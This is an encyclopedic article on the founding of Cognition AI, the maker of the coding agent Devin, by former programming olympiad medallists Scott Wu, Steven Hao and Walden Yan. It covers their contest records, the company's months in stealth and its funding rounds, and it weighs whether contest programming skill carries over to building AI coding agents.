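# The founding of Cognition AI by Scott Wu, Steven Hao and Walden Yan

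## The three founders and their programming contests

Cognition AI, also called Cognition Labs, is an American company that makes Devin, an AI agent for software engineering. An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools and reacting to what happens. Scott Wu, Steven Hao and Walden Yan founded the company in late 2023 and ran it without announcing it or its product until March 2024. Wu is the chief executive, Hao the chief technology officer and Yan the chief product officer, according to the Chinese business site Huxiu's *95后和00后组队，拿下3200亿估值* (2026).

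Scott Wu, Steven Hao and Walden Yan all won gold medals at the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), the yearly world programming contest for secondary-school students. Nearly every profile of Cognition opens with those medals.

### How the contests work

Competitive programmers write programs that solve precisely stated problems within time and memory limits. Bulgaria hosted the first International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) in 1989. The *International Olympiad in Informatics Regulations* (2024) require contestants to have attended secondary school in the autumn before the contest and to be no older than twenty on 1 July of the contest year. Each country sends one to four contestants, chosen through a process that tests their programming.

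The contest takes two days, with three tasks and five hours on each day. Each task is worth 100 points, for a maximum of 600. IOI rules for 2026 divide every task into subtasks, each with its own share of the points. A grading system runs the contestant's program on hidden test cases, and the worst result in a subtask becomes the score for that subtask. A program that passes 49 test cases in a subtask and fails the fiftieth therefore usually earns no points for that subtask, but contestants can resubmit up to 50 times per task and keep their best score on each subtask. The time limits are meant to rule out slow methods. They are often double what the expected solution needs, so a good method written a little clumsily will still pass.

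Full marks on an IOI task can be very rare. IOI Statistics' *Tasks* shows that in 2025, 53 contestants, about 16%, got full marks on the most-solved task. One contestant did so on Triple Peaks, and nobody did on Migrations.

A sample problem illustrates the skill involved. It comes from *Team USA Brings Home the Gold from IOI 2014* (Dean, 2014), a magazine article by the director of the USA Computing Olympiad (USACO), which picks the American team. Two passengers on a road trip run GPS apps that use different maps. Whenever the driver leaves an app's preferred route, that app complains and works out a new route from the car's current position. The task is to find the route to the destination with the fewest total complaints.

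Take a tiny made-up network in which the trip runs from Home to Lake, by way of Park, Quay or both.

| Road | Minutes on map A | Minutes on map B | Complaints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home to Park | 2 | 6 | 1 (from B) |
| Park to Lake | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| Home to Quay | 5 | 2 | 1 (from A) |
| Quay to Lake | 9 | 3 | 1 (from A) |
| Quay to Park | 1 | 4 | 1 (from B) |

To fill in the last column, we first need the quickest time to Lake from every place on each map. On map A it is 2 minutes from Park, 3 from Quay (going through Park) and 4 from Home. On map B it is 6 from Park, 3 from Quay and 5 from Home. A road is on an app's preferred route exactly when the time along the road plus the quickest time from its far end equals the quickest time from its near end. The road from Home to Quay fails this test on map A, because 5 + 3 is 8 and the quickest time from Home is 4, so app A flags it. The same road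 passes on map B, because 2 + 3 is 5.

If we ignore the minutes and treat the complaints as road lengths, the shortest route is Home, Park, Lake, with one complaint. The other two routes have two each.

The solution is therefore three runs of a textbook shortest-path algorithm, one on each map and one on the complaints. Checking every route would also work on a network this small, but a map with 40 two-way choices in a row has more than a trillion routes, and the program would run out of time. Most of the difficulty is in noticing that complaints can be treated as distances. The contestant then has to write the program quickly and without bugs. Dean rated this problem as silver, the middle of the three USACO levels in 2014, and thought that gold problems would challenge even graduate students. IOI contestants are drawn from people who have advanced beyond gold.

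Two other institutions come up often in the founders' biographies. The International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) is for university teams of three who share one computer. Teams get no credit for partial solutions and are ranked by how many problems they solve, then by how fast. Deciding who takes which problem and when to give one up matters a lot.

Codeforces is a website that runs contests all year and rates the people who enter them, much as chess federations rate players. A contestant rated 400 points above another should finish ahead about ten times in eleven. The site's highest title, legendary grandmaster, starts at a rating of 3000.

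### The founders' results

Wu has by far the longest record. He told Stripe cofounder John Collison on the podcast Cheeky Pint that he entered his first mathematics contest as a second-grader, in a division for seventh-graders. He was so upset at winning nothing, he said, that he trained for a year and came back to win. He learned to code at 12 and in 2011 became national champion of MATHCOUNTS, a contest for American middle-school students, according to Stripe's *Cognition CEO Scott Wu on the evolution of AI coding agents*. AoPS Wiki's *AoPS Community Awards*, a list of members' medals kept by the contest-mathematics community, credits him with IOI golds in 2012, 2013 and 2014.

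The last of these, the 2014 IOI in Taipei, is the famous one. Wu reached a perfect score in two hours on the first day and three on the second, with five hours allowed each day. Dean, who led the American team, wrote that nobody at the event, including the judges, had anticipated this. CPHOF's *IOI (37 contests)* lists Wu, Ishraq Huda and Yinzhan Xu in joint first place, though profiles usually say only that Wu came first in the world. A Codeforces post from the time, *IOI 2014 has just finished*, congratulates all three on full marks. The IOI gives no points for speed, so the five hours Wu had left over did not affect his ranking.

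Wu kept competing as an adult. In 2016 he was on the Harvard team that finished third at the ICPC World Finals and won a gold medal. In 2021, while running a startup, he came third in Google Code Jam, a yearly contest open to programmers of any age. His Codeforces rating peaked at 3350. The ten highest-rated people on the site in May 2026 had ratings from 3376 to 3792, though ratings from different years are only roughly comparable.

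Hao was on the same 2014 team and also won gold. Huxiu ranks him sixth, which is consistent with Dean's report that all of Wu's teammates placed in the top 7%, as that would mean 22nd or better. Hao and Wu were close rivals in US contests. USACO results show that both scored a perfect 1,000 in December 2012 and that Hao outscored Wu 633 to 567 in the 2014 US Open, before the team left for Taipei.

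Yan belongs to a later generation of contestants. A school newspaper article, Jesuit Roundup's *Four US High School Students to Represent The Country at the IOI* (2020), names him on that year's American team with Danny Mittal, Alan Chen and William Lin. The pandemic forced the organisers in Singapore to hold the contest online, and Lin won it with a perfect 600, as NUS Computing (2020) reported. Yan came 19th and won gold, according to Huxiu and the newsletter Turing Post. Turing Post quotes him as having trained for "over 1,000 hours". Much of that time went on graph theory, the mathematics of networks like the road map above, and on dynamic programming, which solves a large problem by solving each smaller version of it once and reusing the answers.

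Unlike the Olympic Games, the IOI awards medals by share of the field, which is how Yan won gold in 2020 for finishing 19th. About half of all contestants get a medal, with golds, silvers and bronzes in a ratio close to 1:2:3, so roughly one contestant in twelve gets gold. In 2020, 29 of the 343 contestants (Turing Post's "nearly 400" is too high) won gold, and the cutoff was 479.62 points out of 600, according to IOI Statistics. Yan was in the top 6%, ahead of ten other gold medallists.

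The share was a little higher in Wu and Hao's year. IOI Statistics records 32 golds among 311 contestants in 2014, just over 10%, with a cutoff of 449 points. One contestant with exactly 449 ranked 24th, according to IOI Statistics' *Ranald Yun Shao Lam*, so nine people must have tied on that score. A strict one-in-twelve cutoff would have split the tie, but all nine got gold.

The three gold medals ranged from a tie for first place to 19th place. Even 19th was a very strong result, since every contestant had already come through a national selection.

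### Study and work before Cognition

Wu left high school a year early and went to work in 2014 at Addepar, a company that makes software for wealth managers. AI Engineer's *Scott Wu* describes his job there as performance engineering, which means making software run faster. He then enrolled at Harvard. Profiles disagree on whether he finished, but Wu says he dropped out after two years, and he joked on Cheeky Pint that his only diploma is from middle school.

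Wu studied economics. In a Codeforces thread, *I'm scott_wu. AMA!* (2020), he explained that he had already done a lot of programming and wanted to learn about other fields. He left for Lunchclub, which he founded in 2017 with Vlad Novakovski. Lunchclub used machine learning to match people for professional meetings, and Wu was its chief technology officer until he left in 2022. He is the only one of the three founders whose biography includes founding an earlier company.

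When asked in that thread how he had got from contests to AI, Wu, posting as scott_wu, conceded that algorithmic puzzles and business problems are very different, but he thought habits such as iterating quickly on code and adapting to unfamiliar problems carry over. He also said that academia lacked the quick feedback he liked, and that big technology companies focused too much on completing tasks. The post gives only Wu's own account of his career, and it also advertised jobs at Lunchclub.

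Hao studied mathematics and computer science at MIT. Turing Post says he graduated in 2014, which can't be right, because he finished high school that year. It is unclear whether he graduated at all, since Huxiu's summary says the founders dropped out of Harvard and MIT. He then worked at Scale AI, which prepares the labelled data that other companies use to train AI models.

Some accounts call Hao a "founding engineer" at Scale, but Turing Post's description, "one of the earliest engineers", is safer. Scale started in 2016, two years after Hao finished high school. If he joined after a standard four-year degree, he arrived about two years after the company began, which is early but hardly founding. If he left MIT before finishing, "founding engineer" could be accurate.

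Yan went from school to Harvard and was still a student there when Cognition began. He dropped out in 2024, with a Thiel Fellowship, to work on it full time. Turing Post also calls him an early engineer at Cursor, an AI code editor that later became one of Cognition's main competitors. It doesn't give dates for the job, which is best treated as unconfirmed.

### The contest circle

Wu met Alexandr Wang, who later founded Scale AI, in sixth grade. Wu, from Louisiana, and Wang, from New Mexico, had both qualified for the national round of MATHCOUNTS. They kept in touch over Google Hangouts, and in 2014 they started at Addepar on the same day as two other high-school-aged recruits. Wu told Collison on Cheeky Pint about several others who had competed in the same year and all knew one another: Johnny Ho, a cofounder of the AI search company Perplexity; Demi Guo, who started the video-generation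 company Pika; and Jesse Zhang, who started Decagon, which makes customer-service agents. Wu gives Wang much of the credit for being the first of them to start a company, and thinks the urge to start one is infectious.

The list is impressive, but Wu drew it up from memory with the successes in mind, and nobody in that conversation mentioned contestants who went into more conventional careers. In 2020, writing as scott_wu, he claimed more broadly that joining or founding an early-stage startup had become the most common career for American IOI contestants. That may well be true, but it was his impression, and he gave no count.

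It is much less surprising that they all knew one another, because few Americans compete in programming at this level. USACO invited about two dozen students a year to its summer training camp at Clemson University in South Carolina and chose the four IOI contestants from among them. By 2014 Wu had attended four summers in a row and Hao three, according to Dean, so the two had spent at least three camps together before either finished school. Hao later worked for Wang, Wu's friend from MATHCOUNTS.

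Yan was too young for any of this and reached the IOI six years after Wu and Hao had left it. But most of the camp's instructors were former contestants who had gone on to university, and people like Wu kept entering open contests well into their twenties. Someone Yan's age could therefore get to know the older medallists without having competed in an olympiad with them.

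## How the company was formed, and its months in secret

Wu left Lunchclub in 2022. The first event firmly connected with Cognition is a hackathon in November 2023, where he and some friends built things quickly to see what worked. He has said little publicly about the year or so in between.

Wu probably belonged to South Park Commons for part of the time between his two companies. It is a community and investor for people who have left one thing and not yet decided what to start next. Its members call this stage "minus one" because founders must work out what to launch before they launch at zero. South Park Commons calls Wu an alum but gives no dates for his membership, so the timing is inferred from the gap between his companies. He has also been on its podcast, where the topics included how to know when to move on from an idea. Its portfolio page, *Cognition*, lists the company under 2023.

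Hao had joined Scale AI in 2018 after four years at MIT, according to *Cognition*, Yuan and Chen's company profile for the investment researchers Contrary Research. Yan cofounded a startup called DeepReason in 2022 and left it in 2023, then worked on Cursor only from June to August that year. Cursor had come out in May, so these dates support Turing Post's description of him as an early engineer there.

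### The cryptocurrency plan

Berber Jin reported in The Wall Street Journal's *A Peter Thiel-Backed AI Startup, Cognition Labs, Seeks $2 Billion Valuation* on 30 March 2024 that Cognition "was first conceived as a crypto company" and changed direction as AI took over Silicon Valley. Jin makes the claim in half a sentence and gives no source for it, but credits the fundraising news to people familiar with the matter. None of the founders seems to have publicly confirmed or denied the claim.

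Yuan and Chen also write that the founders first explored cryptocurrency projects, and they date the change to late 2022. This is weak support, because their wording is close to Jin's and they may be repeating it. They also call Wu a Harvard graduate, which he says he isn't. Late 2022 is also hard to fit with the founders' jobs, because Yan was still at a crypto startup in 2023 and Hao was at Scale.

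That startup, DeepReason, is the best circumstantial evidence for the claim. It made security tools for smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain and often control large sums of money that a bug can let a thief steal. Soma Capital, an investor, describes DeepReason's method as formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program does what its specification requires. So Yan had been working in crypto shortly before Cognition, on software that checks other people's code. Short biographies of him usually leave out DeepReason, so Wu appears to be the only one of the three with an earlier startup.

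Jin's source may have had Yan's startup in mind, or the three may have discussed a crypto company together. Wu's own recollection doesn't mention crypto. He told Dan Shipper, in Every's *Transcript* of a 2025 podcast, that he and his friends were exploring ideas in AI and were drawn to AI coding because they were "just nerds". According to the show notes for Lenny's Newsletter's *Inside Devin*, another interview, the conversation covers eight pivots Cognition made before settling on its approach, but the notes don't list them. At least one founder probably brought a crypto idea with him, but the claim that Cognition itself began as a crypto company rests on half a sentence by Jin.

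### From hackathon to corporation

In the Lenny's Newsletter interview, Wu recalled a hackathon in November 2023, another in December, an official start in January 2024, the first users trying a prototype in February, the launch in March and the first customers in April. He was illustrating how fast the company moves, so he may have tidied the sequence a little. Other accounts agree with his where they overlap. Turing Post puts the first hackathon around Thanksgiving (23 November), in an Airbnb that the founders rented and filled with friends. By Christmas they had a prototype that impressed them.

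At that point, according to Turing Post, Cognition "wasn't really a company". Wu told Every that the group was "walking our way into building a company". He said they committed after the tinkering, as they became more confident that AI coding would take off and that reinforcement learning would work. In reinforcement learning, a model tries actions and is adjusted according to how well they succeed. Wu also committed because he had already run one startup and felt he could do better, and he would rather try and fail than wonder whether he could have done it.

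A company that starts this way has no obvious birthday, and published accounts disagree about the date.

**August 2023** is the date with the weakest support. Some reference accounts give it and cite The Wall Street Journal and Harvard's student newspaper, the Crimson, but neither article gives a month. Jin wrote only that work on the product began "last year". Yan finished at Cursor in August, so some informal work could have started then, though nobody has said it did.

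Turing Post reports that the founders' LinkedIn pages date the company to November 2023. Mollman (2024) gives the same month in the Fortune article *AI startup Cognition Labs, founded in November, seeks $2 billion valuation*. Jeremy Stern's 2026 profile in the magazine Colossus gives the date as 17 November, the day OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman. That was six days before Thanksgiving, close enough that Stern and Turing Post may be describing the same gathering.

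In Bloomberg Law's *Gold-Medalist Coders Build an AI That Can Do Their Job for Them* (2024), published on 12 March, the day of the launch, the reporter wrote that Cognition "didn't even officially exist as a corporation until two months ago". Slashdot reposted the opening, which includes this line, under the same title. This matches Wu's "official" start in January 2024. It may be why Nasdaq Private Market's *Cognition AI Stock*, a page for people trading shares in private companies, gives 2024 as the founding year.

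A certificate of incorporation would show when Cognition was legally formed. A Form D, the notice American companies usually file with the securities regulator after selling shares privately, might narrow down the date. No published account appears to cite either document.

The closest thing to an official record is a trademark application. TrademarkDir's *COGNITION Trademark*, a copy of US trademark data, shows that Cognition AI, Inc. applied for the name on 4 April 2024 and claimed to have first used it on 4 January. Applicants supply the date of first use themselves, and a company can start using a name before or after it incorporates. The date is also slightly odd for this product, because the application covers online software for generating code and the company claimed use "in commerce" from the same day, yet Wu says that outside users first got the prototype in February. Perhaps the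 company's lawyer wrote down the day it began calling itself Cognition.

The simplest reading is that the project began in November 2023 and the corporation in January 2024. Bloomberg's reporter and the trademark lawyer presumably both got their dates from the company, so the evidence for January is less independent than it looks. But the founders had no obvious reason to make the company sound younger to only one of them, and the two dates are consistent with each other.

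### Working in secret

Cognition operated in secret, or in "stealth" as startups call it, for less than four months, from the Thanksgiving hackathon to the launch. It was incorporated for only about the last two months. Bloomberg's reporter found a staff of ten who split their time between Airbnbs in Silicon Valley and home offices in New York, according to the passage on Slashdot. The trademark record lists an address on Union Square in Manhattan, and Nasdaq Private Market still lists New York as the headquarters, although the company is now based in San Francisco.

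The founders kept the company and its product from the public, but quite a few people knew about them. Friends had come to the hackathons, investors had seen enough to put in money, and the first outside users had the prototype in February. Bloomberg's reporter must also have known before the launch, since the article came out that day with details of the staff and where they worked. OpenAI supplied the models that Devin relied on, The Wall Street Journal reported, but it may not have known about Devin, because customers can use its models without explaining what they are building.

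Yan asked Bloomberg to leave his status at Harvard vague, and the reporter wrote that he had been at the university "until recently."

Later in March, the Thiel Fellowship named Yan as one of its 20 new fellows. Peter Thiel, the billionaire cofounder of PayPal, started the programme in 2011 to pay young people to build things instead of studying. Gong and Kukulowicz (2024) reported in the Crimson article *Five Harvard Students Just Won $100,000 From Peter Thiel* that each fellow receives $100,000 over two years to spend as they like, on the main condition that they drop out. Yan was one of five from Harvard. The Thiel Foundation (2024) described Cognition in its announcement as "an applied AI lab focused on reasoning", with Devin as its flagship product.

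Gong and Kukulowicz list Yan in the class of 2024, so he would normally have graduated that spring. Yuan and Chen say he dropped out in 2023. Both could be right if he stopped attending in 2023 and made his departure final the next year. Adarsh Hiremath, another of the five Harvard fellows, said he had dropped out but also described himself as on indefinite leave, so the line between dropping out and taking leave is not sharp.

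The grant money can hardly have mattered to Cognition, since Thiel's venture capital firm, Founders Fund, had by then led a $21 million investment in the company, more than 200 times as much. The fellowship also offered contacts among founders and investors, but Cognition already had Thiel as a backer.

### Two rounds of funding in about two months

The Wall Street Journal reported that the $21 million deal valued Cognition at $350 million, and that Thiel personally helped lead his firm's investment. Turing Post calls the deal the Series A, the usual name for a startup's first large round, and dates it to March 2024. The investors must have agreed to it by 12 March, when Bloomberg reported it. If the $350 million includes the new money, they bought 6% of the company. Cognition had a staff of ten, so the valuation was $35 million per employee.

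Bloomberg named one other backer, Elad Gil, a former Twitter executive who invests in startups. South Park Commons has a longer list that includes Patrick and John Collison of Stripe, Tony Xu of the delivery company DoorDash, the AI investor Sarah Guo and Fred Ehrsam, a cofounder of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. John Collison, who interviewed Wu on Cheeky Pint, therefore has a stake in the company. The list doesn't give dates for their investments, but it can't include only Series A investors, because it has 8VC and Lux Capital, which Turing Post first mentions in rounds from 2025 and 2026.

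The Series A investors had little to go on besides the people and the prototype. They could look up the contest results and ask Wu's earlier investors about him; Yuan and Chen name the venture firms Lightspeed and Coatue as backers of Lunchclub. They could also watch the prototype work and, if they signed late enough, talk to people who had used it for a few weeks. Devin had no sales, and almost no other programmers had heard of it.

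Cognition's valuation rose quickly after the launch. By 30 March, eighteen days later, the company had turned down offers at valuations close to $1 billion and was discussing one at up to $2 billion, according to The Wall Street Journal. It still had no meaningful revenue. Benjamin (2024), in *AI News*, reported on 25 April that Cognition had raised $175 million at a $2 billion valuation. Founders Fund also led this round, according to Turing Post.

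By holding out for a higher valuation, the founders kept more of the company for themselves and the earlier shareholders. If these valuations include the new money, they gave up 8.75% of the company to raise $175 million at $2 billion, instead of the 17.5% they would have given up at $1 billion.

In the few weeks that the company's valuation took to rise nearly sixfold, investors had seen its public demonstrations, a benchmark score and an enormous reaction online. They could also compare it with other deals. The Wall Street Journal noted that the French AI developer Mistral had reached a $2 billion valuation in December, a roughly sevenfold rise since the previous summer, and that Magic AI, another coding startup, had raised $117 million in February. GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types, had grown by 30% in a quarter to 1.3 million subscribers, which was evidence of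 demand for AI coding tools in general.

Investors could not tell from any of this whether Devin could do useful work inside a large company's software. On a podcast that Mollman quoted, the venture capitalist David Sacks said he liked the idea of an agent for starting new software projects but thought existing code would be much harder. He added that Devin was "gonna demo really well". An investor watching a demonstration in March would have seen Devin at its best. Public criticism of one of the launch videos spread in mid-April, after the talks at $2 billion had begun but before news of the finished deal.

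Some observers saw a bubble, including Albert Edwards, a strategist at the bank Société Générale, whom Mollman quoted comparing the excitement about AI with the late 1990s. The Wall Street Journal reported an estimate by the venture firm Sequoia that the AI industry spent $50 billion in 2023 on chips for training advanced models and brought in $3 billion of revenue. These worries were about the whole industry, but they applied especially to Cognition, which had only just found its first customers.

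In September 2024, five months after its second funding round, Cognition had annual recurring revenue of $1 million, according to the company's own figures in Turing Post. The round had valued the company at $2 billion, or 2,000 times that revenue. By June 2025 annual recurring revenue had grown to $73 million, and the same valuation was about 27 times revenue.

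## The early team and the case for hiring contest programmers

Cognition had ten staff when it launched Devin on 12 March 2024. In the launch post, *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer* (2024), Wu wrote that the founding team "has 10 IOI gold medals" and had worked at Cursor, Scale AI, Lunchclub, Modal, Google DeepMind, Waymo and Nuro. The company still had that line on its careers page, *Join the team*, in May 2026. Five people appear to have won all ten medals: the three founders, Neal Wu and Andrew He.

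### The early staff

Neal Wu, Scott's older brother, took first place in MATHCOUNTS in seventh grade, but the American team's head coach, Rob Kolstad, rated him only "very good" at mathematics, according to *Teen Mathletes Do Battle at Algorithm Olympics*, a 2010 article in Wired. Neal's greater talent was for solving problems creatively in code. He came 13th at the 2010 IOI, according to the USA Computing Olympiad's *USA Wins World High School Programming Championships* (2010). He has three IOI golds and must have won one every year, since he first competed there in 2008 and finished school in 2010. He was runner-up in Google Code Jam in 2012, graduated from Harvard in 2014, and worked at Facebook and Google before joining his brother.

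Andrew He was on the 2014 American IOI team with Scott Wu and Hao, and won gold that year and the next. He was on the MIT team that came second at the 2019 ICPC World Finals, and in 2021 he won the Facebook Hacker Cup, an open contest that Facebook had started partly to find engineers to hire. His Codeforces rating peaked at 3843, almost 500 points above Scott Wu's best. One of the launch demonstrations showed Devin fixing bugs in an open-source competitive programming book maintained by someone called Andrew, presumably him.

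The other five are harder to name, but Wu's list of employers gives a few clues. Yan came from Cursor, Hao from Scale AI and Scott Wu from Lunchclub, which leaves Modal (cloud computing for AI), Google DeepMind, and the self-driving companies Waymo and Nuro. Hao had also worked on self-driving technology at Scale, where he dealt with sensor fusion (combining readings from a vehicle's different sensors), according to Mplify's *Steven Hao*. The day after the launch, huikang (2024) told other Codeforces users in *Cognition, competitive programmers, and Devin, the first AI software engineer* that "mostly competitive programmers" had built the startup, so some of the other five may have competed too, without winning an IOI gold.

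### Ten golds, without Korotkevich

| Person | IOI golds | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Scott Wu | 3 | 2012, 2013, 2014 |
| Neal Wu | 3 | 2008, 2009, 2010 |
| Andrew He | 2 | 2014, 2015 |
| Steven Hao | 1 | 2014 |
| Walden Yan | 1 | 2020 |
| Total | 10 | |

The company's figure is right, then, though the Wu brothers won six of the ten.

Many accounts of the early team also include Gennady Korotkevich, a Belarusian known online as "tourist" and widely regarded as the best competitive programmer ever. He won an IOI gold every year from 2007 to 2012, the first at age 12. The Codeforces user loyalixa reported that in August 2024 Korotkevich became the first person to reach a Codeforces rating of 4000, and that the site created a rank above legendary grandmaster and named it after him.

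Scott Wu can't have included Korotkevich in his count. The three founders have five golds between them, and Korotkevich's six would bring the total to eleven. Adding Neal Wu and Andrew He makes it sixteen.

The date he joined is less certain. He was working at Cognition by March 2025, and some accounts put him there at the launch. He probably joined later, because the company was advertising its medals at the launch and would hardly have left out six belonging to the most successful contestant in IOI history. He may also have been helping in some way already, without the company considering him part of the founding team.

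### Former founders

Cognition also often points out that many of its staff had started companies. Wu told Cheeky Pint in August 2025 that he thought 21 of the first 35 or so employees had, or about 60%. The company repeats the figure on its recruiting page at 3Blue1Brown, a mathematics video channel it partners with.

The 35 people Wu described were the whole company just before it bought Windsurf, a maker of AI coding software, in July 2025, rather than the founding team of ten. Nearly all were engineers by background, but only about 19 did what he called core engineering. "Founded a company" is a much looser credential than an IOI gold, since nobody publishes a ranking of founders and Cognition doesn't say how big or successful the 21 startups were. Scott Wu qualifies through Lunchclub and Yan through DeepReason.

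By then Cognition's hiring test suited founders at least as well as medallists. Wu said the company basically interviewed candidates by asking them to build their own version of Devin, a complete working agent, in six to eight hours. Candidates have to decide what the agent should do, what to leave out and when it is good enough, whereas IOI organisers make those choices for contestants. Wu said he was looking for people who understand technical concepts well, have a sense of what to build and can manage themselves. He expected knowledge of details, such as the syntax of a particular language, to matter less.

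### Is teaching an AI to program an algorithmic problem?

Wu's case for contest programmers was that building an AI to write code is "deeply algorithmic", a phrase that Yuan and Chen quote, and so suits people with the founders' background. Spelled out, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. Programming is a long series of decisions, and early ones affect what is possible later.
2. Getting a machine to make such decisions well is a deep algorithmic problem.
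3. Contest programmers are unusually good at deep algorithmic problems.
4. So a team of contest programmers has an edge in building an AI programmer.

The claim about long series of decisions is correct. Wu wrote in the launch post that Devin could carry out tasks needing thousands of decisions. Suppose a task needs 1,000, any uncorrected mistake ruins it, and the agent gets each decision right 99% of the time. It will finish about one such task in 23,000. At 99.9%, it will finish about 37% of them. An agent therefore has to be extremely reliable at each step or good at noticing and undoing its mistakes. It also can't try every possible sequence of actions to find one that works, and contest programmers spend years on problems with that same constraint.

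Wu's description of this decision-making as algorithmic is weak support for hiring contest programmers, because the word means something different in contests. Contestants look for a method that can be proven correct. Developers have no such proof that an agent will choose sensibly in an unfamiliar codebase, so they change its instructions, tools or training, run it on many tasks and see whether it does better. A knack for finding provably correct methods may not help much with that experimental work. Early versions of Devin also ran on OpenAI's models, so much of the decision-making that Wu called algorithmic came from a system that Cognition hadn't built.

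Reinforcement learning is closer to contests, since it works best on tasks that a program can score automatically. People who spent their teens being graded on hidden test cases know how a scoring system can go wrong. But Wu told Cheeky Pint that reinforcement learning is heading towards the ability to solve any benchmark, and that the hard question will then be what the benchmark should be. Contest organisers set the benchmark for contestants, so the people who write contest problems have more relevant practice.

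Yuan and Chen go further than Wu and trace the idea for Devin to a wish to turn the thinking behind competitive programming into an AI system. The team may have seen it that way, but most software engineers' daily work is not much like competitive programming.

### Essential and accidental complexity

The obvious objection to hiring contest programmers is that contest problems are short, fully specified and automatically judged, whereas engineers deal with vague requirements, old code and other people. Wu explained this difference well on Cheeky Pint, using a pair of terms that come from a 1986 essay by the computer scientist Fred Brooks.

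Wu uses "essential complexity" to mean deciding what the software should do. Some of these decisions are large, such as the choice of architecture. Others are tiny, such as whether the program should show an error when an account balance falls below zero. Accidental complexity is everything else, including the work of keeping a system running as it grows and the standard features that everyone knows a program needs. Wu thinks the decisions are the substance of software engineering, but that engineers have spent 80% or 90% of their time on the rest.

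By Wu's own account, then, contests give little practice in the part of the job he considers most important or in the part that takes up most of the time. If a balance could be negative in an IOI task, the problem statement would specify that and how to handle it. Contestants also have no servers to configure and no colleagues' code to read. The remaining work is finding a fast, correct method, which is a real but small part of engineering.

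Wu gave an example from the internal benchmark of junior developer tasks that Cognition uses to test models. The model has to repair a Grafana dashboard, a page of charts for monitoring software. The server turns out to be running the wrong version of a package, so the model has to read the errors, work out which version is needed, install it, run everything again and check that the numbers look right. Wu said that the difficulty there is perhaps not "some algorithmic coding thing".

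A defender of the contest programmers could argue that Cognition hired them to build a machine that would repair dashboards, and Wu says that Devin now does much of the company's own routine implementation. That argument is fair, but whoever trains or tests the machine still has to know what a good repair looks like, and people who had worked at Scale, Google or Waymo would have learned that at work.

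There isn't much evidence on whether contest skill carries over. Wu thought in 2020 that some of his contest habits had, but he based this only on his own career. Huikang was impressed that this team had produced a working AI engineer when startups with more money and an earlier start had not. That comparison relies on the launch demonstrations and includes only one successful company. Cognition's later growth doesn't show whether contest skill mattered either, because the team had startup experience and jobs at good AI companies as well as contest medals, and they started just as the underlying models were getting much better.

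### Hiring people you already know

The practical argument is more modest but better supported by the evidence. Cognition went from a hackathon to a public launch in less than four months, which left little time to recruit strangers. Scott Wu, Hao and Andrew He were three of the four members of the 2014 American IOI team. In December 2013 they and Ray Li posted a short proof of Cayley's formula, which gives the number of ways to connect *n* labelled points into a network without loops as *n* to the power *n* − 2. They posted another proof the following September. Hao and He then overlapped at MIT for three years. By late 2023 the three had known one another for about a decade, and Neal Wu was Scott's brother.

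Friends from any earlier job could have provided the same trust, but contests also provide a public record of ability. Founders often overrate their friends, and with that record, Wu didn't have to rely on his own opinion of Andrew He's ability.

Grant Sanderson, who runs 3Blue1Brown, visited when everyone was still coding in one shared house, and the team reminded him of athletes training for the Olympics. He noticed that they all spoke highly of one another. Sanderson is a friend of Cognition's president, Russell Kaplan, and wrote this on the company's recruiting page, so praise is to be expected, but his account fits what else is known about the team.

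A company that hires from one circle also tends to share that circle's blind spots. Wu admitted on Cheeky Pint that Cognition had underinvested in many functions, perhaps because the team hadn't thought about them enough. This did little harm at first, when Cognition had no customers and didn't need a sales department. By mid-2025, the gaps were large enough to be one of the reasons Cognition acquired Windsurf. Google had hired away Windsurf's leaders and much of its core research and product engineering team, but the people left behind included its marketing, finance, operations and customer-facing engineering staff. Wu saw a natural fit because Cognition was behind in those areas.

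### When AI wins the contests

Wu expected contest skills to become less rare. In the introduction to *Building Cognition*, an Invest Like the Best podcast episode recorded about a year after Cognition's founding, the host reports Wu's prediction that AI would surpass the world's best competitive programmer "within one to two years". That would be between late 2025 and late 2026.

In August 2025 OpenAI announced that one of its systems had ranked sixth at that year's IOI, behind five of the 330 human contestants and ahead of every other AI entrant. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal-level score at the International Olympiad* reports that the system worked under the same time and submission limits as the students. IOI Statistics' *Rain Jiang* lists the sixth-placed human's score as 526.41 out of 600, so the system must have scored at least that. The result did not yet fulfil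 Wu's prediction, because five teenagers had beaten the system and the best adult competitors weren't there.

At the ICPC World Finals a month later, an OpenAI system solved all twelve problems, the best human team solved eleven, and a Google system solved ten. The humans competed in teams of three university students, so this still wasn't a match against Korotkevich, but it came well within the period Wu's forecast covered. Models have improved a great deal since then, and as of the end of 2026 his forecast has almost certainly come true.

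The IOI result also bears on Wu's argument for hiring contest programmers. OpenAI used a group of general-purpose models and trained none of them specially for the contest, so a developer evidently doesn't have to build contest thinking into a system by hand. In the same month that OpenAI announced a gold-medal score, Wu was still calling Devin a junior engineer that made some terrible decisions. AI systems, at least, excelled at contests well before they were competent at ordinary engineering. People are different, since someone who learns one difficult thing quickly will often learn another, but the gap is a reason not to treat the two skills as one.

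A medal now gives employers weaker proof of a scarce skill, because anyone can pay to have a model solve a well-specified algorithmic problem. It can still be good evidence about the person who won it. A gold from 2014 still shows that a teenager learned a hard subject thoroughly and performed under pressure. Recent online ratings are less reliable. Codeforces was already restricting AI tools in 2024, and an employer looking at a new rating has to wonder how much of it the candidate earned. Results from contests where organisers can watch the contestants are more reliable. Cognition's practice of having candidates spend a day building an agent comes closer to the actual work, though an employer using such a test today would also have to decide how much AI help to allow.

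## The first aim: an agent that does a software engineer's work

In the March 2024 launch post, Wu called Cognition "an applied AI lab focused on reasoning" and wrote that "code is just the beginning". He expected solving reasoning to open up many other disciplines. Devin had the narrower job of taking a software task from a person, doing all of it with an engineer's ordinary tools and handing back the result.

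### Two bets on where AI was going

According to Turing Post, the founders expected from the start that reinforcement learning would take language models beyond imitating text, and that AI products would move from completing text to acting as agents.

The language models of 2023 learned mainly by predicting the next word in text people had written. A model trained this way learns what a bug fix usually looks like, but nothing in the training checks whether a fix works. With reinforcement learning, a developer might have the model try to fix the same bug 100 times, and eight of the attempts might pass the tests. Training then makes the choices in those eight attempts more likely. After many thousands of bugs, the model gets better at writing fixes that work, sometimes by methods nobody taught it.

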